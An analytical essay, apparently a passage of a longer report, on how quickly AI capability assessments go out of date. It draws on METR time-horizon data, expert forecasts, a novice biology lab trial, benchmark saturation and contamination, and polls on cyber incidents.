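The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey run between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It asked AI experts, superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and members of the public to predict METR's longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. On 8 May METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Mythos Preview. With almost eight months of the year left, that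 was already above the public's median and only 18 minutes below the experts'.

The experts' median forecast implied a doubling time of about 216 days, longer than any of METR's own estimates. AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.2 months. At that rate, it would have reached about 6 hours by the end of the year. Extending the recent trend would therefore have produced a safer forecast than asking experts.

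Measurement delays also made the forecast seem to age faster than it did. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, 13 days before the survey opened. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks and that some notable models never get one. The panel was therefore partly forecasting the published score of a model that already existed. An evaluator who measures a margin from the best published score has the same problem, because the real frontier may already be closer to the threshold than that score.

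METR's update log contains a result that became doubtful even sooner. On 20 February 2026, METR added time horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Eleven days later, on 3 March, it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements, without any new model or harness being involved. An evaluator who relies on another group's figures needs to follow its corrections as well as new releases.

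Estimates of Anthropic's recent speed-up also changed within weeks. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on recursive self-improvement (AI systems speeding up their own development), gives three estimates. Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5-fold or more, and its documentation for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7-fold. METR published a figure of 1.9 about six weeks after the first estimate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher than the Haiku estimate because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. The first estimate remained consistent with the later figures because Anthropic had stated it as a minimum.

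| Finding | What overtook it | Time it lasted | When a six-month check would have come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber horizons double every 8 months | AISI's new estimate | about 3 months | 3 months late |
| Cyber horizons double every 4.7 months | Two new models | about 3 months | 3 months late |
| OpenAI's newest coding model is below High | The next coding model | 49 days | 4 months late |
| OpenAI's highest cyber rating is High | Tests of Astra | 183 days | 2 days early |
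| Experts expect 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | A model nearly reached it | 18 days | 5 months late |
| METR's horizons of 20 February | A correction | 11 days | 5 months late |

New models or new analysis caused every change in these rows. None shows a released model with fixed weights becoming more capable. Mythos Preview changed while keeping the same name, but its newer checkpoint probably had different weights. The table is therefore good evidence for testing each new model before release, but it provides almost no evidence about how often to retest an old one.

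### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Cyber tests can produce a result within days, but laboratory trials with people take so much longer that developers have usually released stronger models by the time the results appear. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, which ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The trial tested whether language models help inexperienced people with laboratory work that could be misused to help make a biological weapon.

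They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. The first group, of 77 people, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory to work on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

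The main measure was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people (5.2%) succeeded in the group with AI models, compared with 5 (6.6%) in the internet group. Other results leaned in favor of the group with models. In that group, 68.8% completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55.3% in the internet group (p = 0.059). More people in the group with models also reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues added an analysis of all the tasks together. It estimated that access to models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.6.

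The trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect on the main measure. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, far above the rates they found. At the actual rate in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the sample-size formula used earlier for comparing checkpoints, a new trial would need about 320 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models gave no help, even in 2025.

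Hong and colleagues published the trial on 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session. A six-month validity period from that session would have ended four days after publication. GPT-5 was among the newest models participants used, and they had it for only about the last two weeks of the trial. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 16 points higher than GPT-5 on Epoch's general index, a gap equal to more than a year of growth at the frontier's recent rate.

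The trial remains the best public evidence about what mid-2025 models did for novices with four hours of training in using them. The internet group's results don't depend on any AI model, so researchers can use them to plan a larger trial. The trial also showed a wide gap between models' benchmark scores and their usefulness in practical work. Leading models already outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks, yet participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. So a newer model's higher benchmark score is not enough to show that novices will do better in the laboratory.

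But the trial can't show that newer models give novices little help. Participants struggled to assemble DNA partly because the models often suggested wrong sequences and reagents. Later models may make fewer of those mistakes, and novices may get better at using the models. The upper limit of 2.6 applies only to the models and users tested, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate or applying it to models with added tools.

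Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports a much larger effect. In AISI's research, non-experts with AI models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. The two results are compatible because writing a good plan and carrying it out require different skills. The laboratory trial therefore provides little support for an assessment that assumes novices will fail at the planning stage.

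### When the test runs out

Repeating an evaluation helps only if the test can still measure improvement. The longest task in the cyber suite that AISI uses to estimate time horizons takes an expert 12 hours. With the cap of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Repeating the same tasks in six months would give nearly the same score no matter how much more capable the next model was.

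METR had a similar problem. It added its warning about horizons above 16 hours on 8 May 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new capability measurements on 20 November, more than six months later. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer, and others that require judgement. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on the judgement tasks. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

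A test can also become less valid after it is published, because models can learn the answers in training. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well models turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of the answers, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version too, so memorisation is unlikely to explain most of its advantage. The new version will become less valid in the same way, because information about those 20 flaws can enter the training data of later models.

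Public benchmarks outside security have also become saturated. Models saturated Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath, in about 14 months. SWE-bench Verified lost much of its value partly because some of its checks rejected correct solutions. Faulty questions can make scores level off below 100%, and an evaluator could mistake that plateau for the limit of the models' ability.

A validity period should therefore allow time to write harder tasks. AISI spent five months building its Zero Energy network. If an evaluator starts work on a replacement only after models have saturated the old test, a six-month validity period may be almost over before the new test is ready.

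### Findings that have not changed

From June to September 2026, Anthropic concluded that several successive models had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Each assessment covered a different model and replaced the last one as evidence about Anthropic's newest model, so the series can't show how long any one finding would have stayed reliable without retesting. In August the company also raised its rating of the risk from known types of weapons, after it discovered the gap in its classifier, so two findings about the same broad danger can go out of date at different speeds.

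On 7 October 2026 Epoch AI reported that surveys it ran with the polling company Ipsos in June and September had found no detectable increase in US adults' likelihood of experiencing cyber incidents since Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June. Models' scores on cyber tests rose over roughly the same period, so the polls are a reminder that a more capable model does not immediately cause more harm. Safeguards, limited access and better defences may delay the effect, and criminals need time to adopt new tools.

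The polls can't rule out a modest rise. If each had 1,000 respondents and 10% of them reported an incident in June, the true share would have had to reach about 14% in September for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Surveys of individuals can also miss attacks on companies and break-ins that the victims haven't noticed. By 18 November, the finding had stood for only six weeks, and Epoch AI had published no newer poll on the question.

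### The effect of choosing dramatic cases

Most of these cases are well known because something changed quickly, which makes them a poor sample for estimating how long a typical assessment lasts. Suppose 10 of 100 assessments become outdated within six months, and people write about all 10 but only 9 of the other 90. A reader will then find 19 cases, more than half of which became outdated within six months, compared with 10% of all the assessments.

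The cases also overlap. Mythos Preview helped break AISI's February trend, nearly reached the experts' forecast, and reached the limits of both AISI's and METR's tasks. These are better counted as one jump that several groups measured, because counting them as four separate failures would exaggerate how often capability jumps.

Other assessments look durable only because nobody has repeated them. A company that tested a model in March and never repeated the test with a newer harness has no failure to report. A two-month-old assessment that still appears sound has lasted at least two months, but it is too early to count it as a success or a failure at six months.

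Even a complete list of benchmark results could exaggerate how fast models are improving at real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites OpenAI's data on how its staff use AI. In that data, the length of the real research tasks that models completed with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, whereas ordinary work is messier. METR has found that its agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

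Naam's evidence gives good reason to doubt forecasts that extend benchmark trends to whole research projects. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, where attackers can easily check their results and try again. For a model that might help people break into networks, the faster benchmark trend is safer to plan with. An assessment of whether a model can run a research programme on its own also needs evidence from real projects. The slower growth in OpenAI's data would justify a longer validity period for such an assessment only if growth stayed slow in later models.
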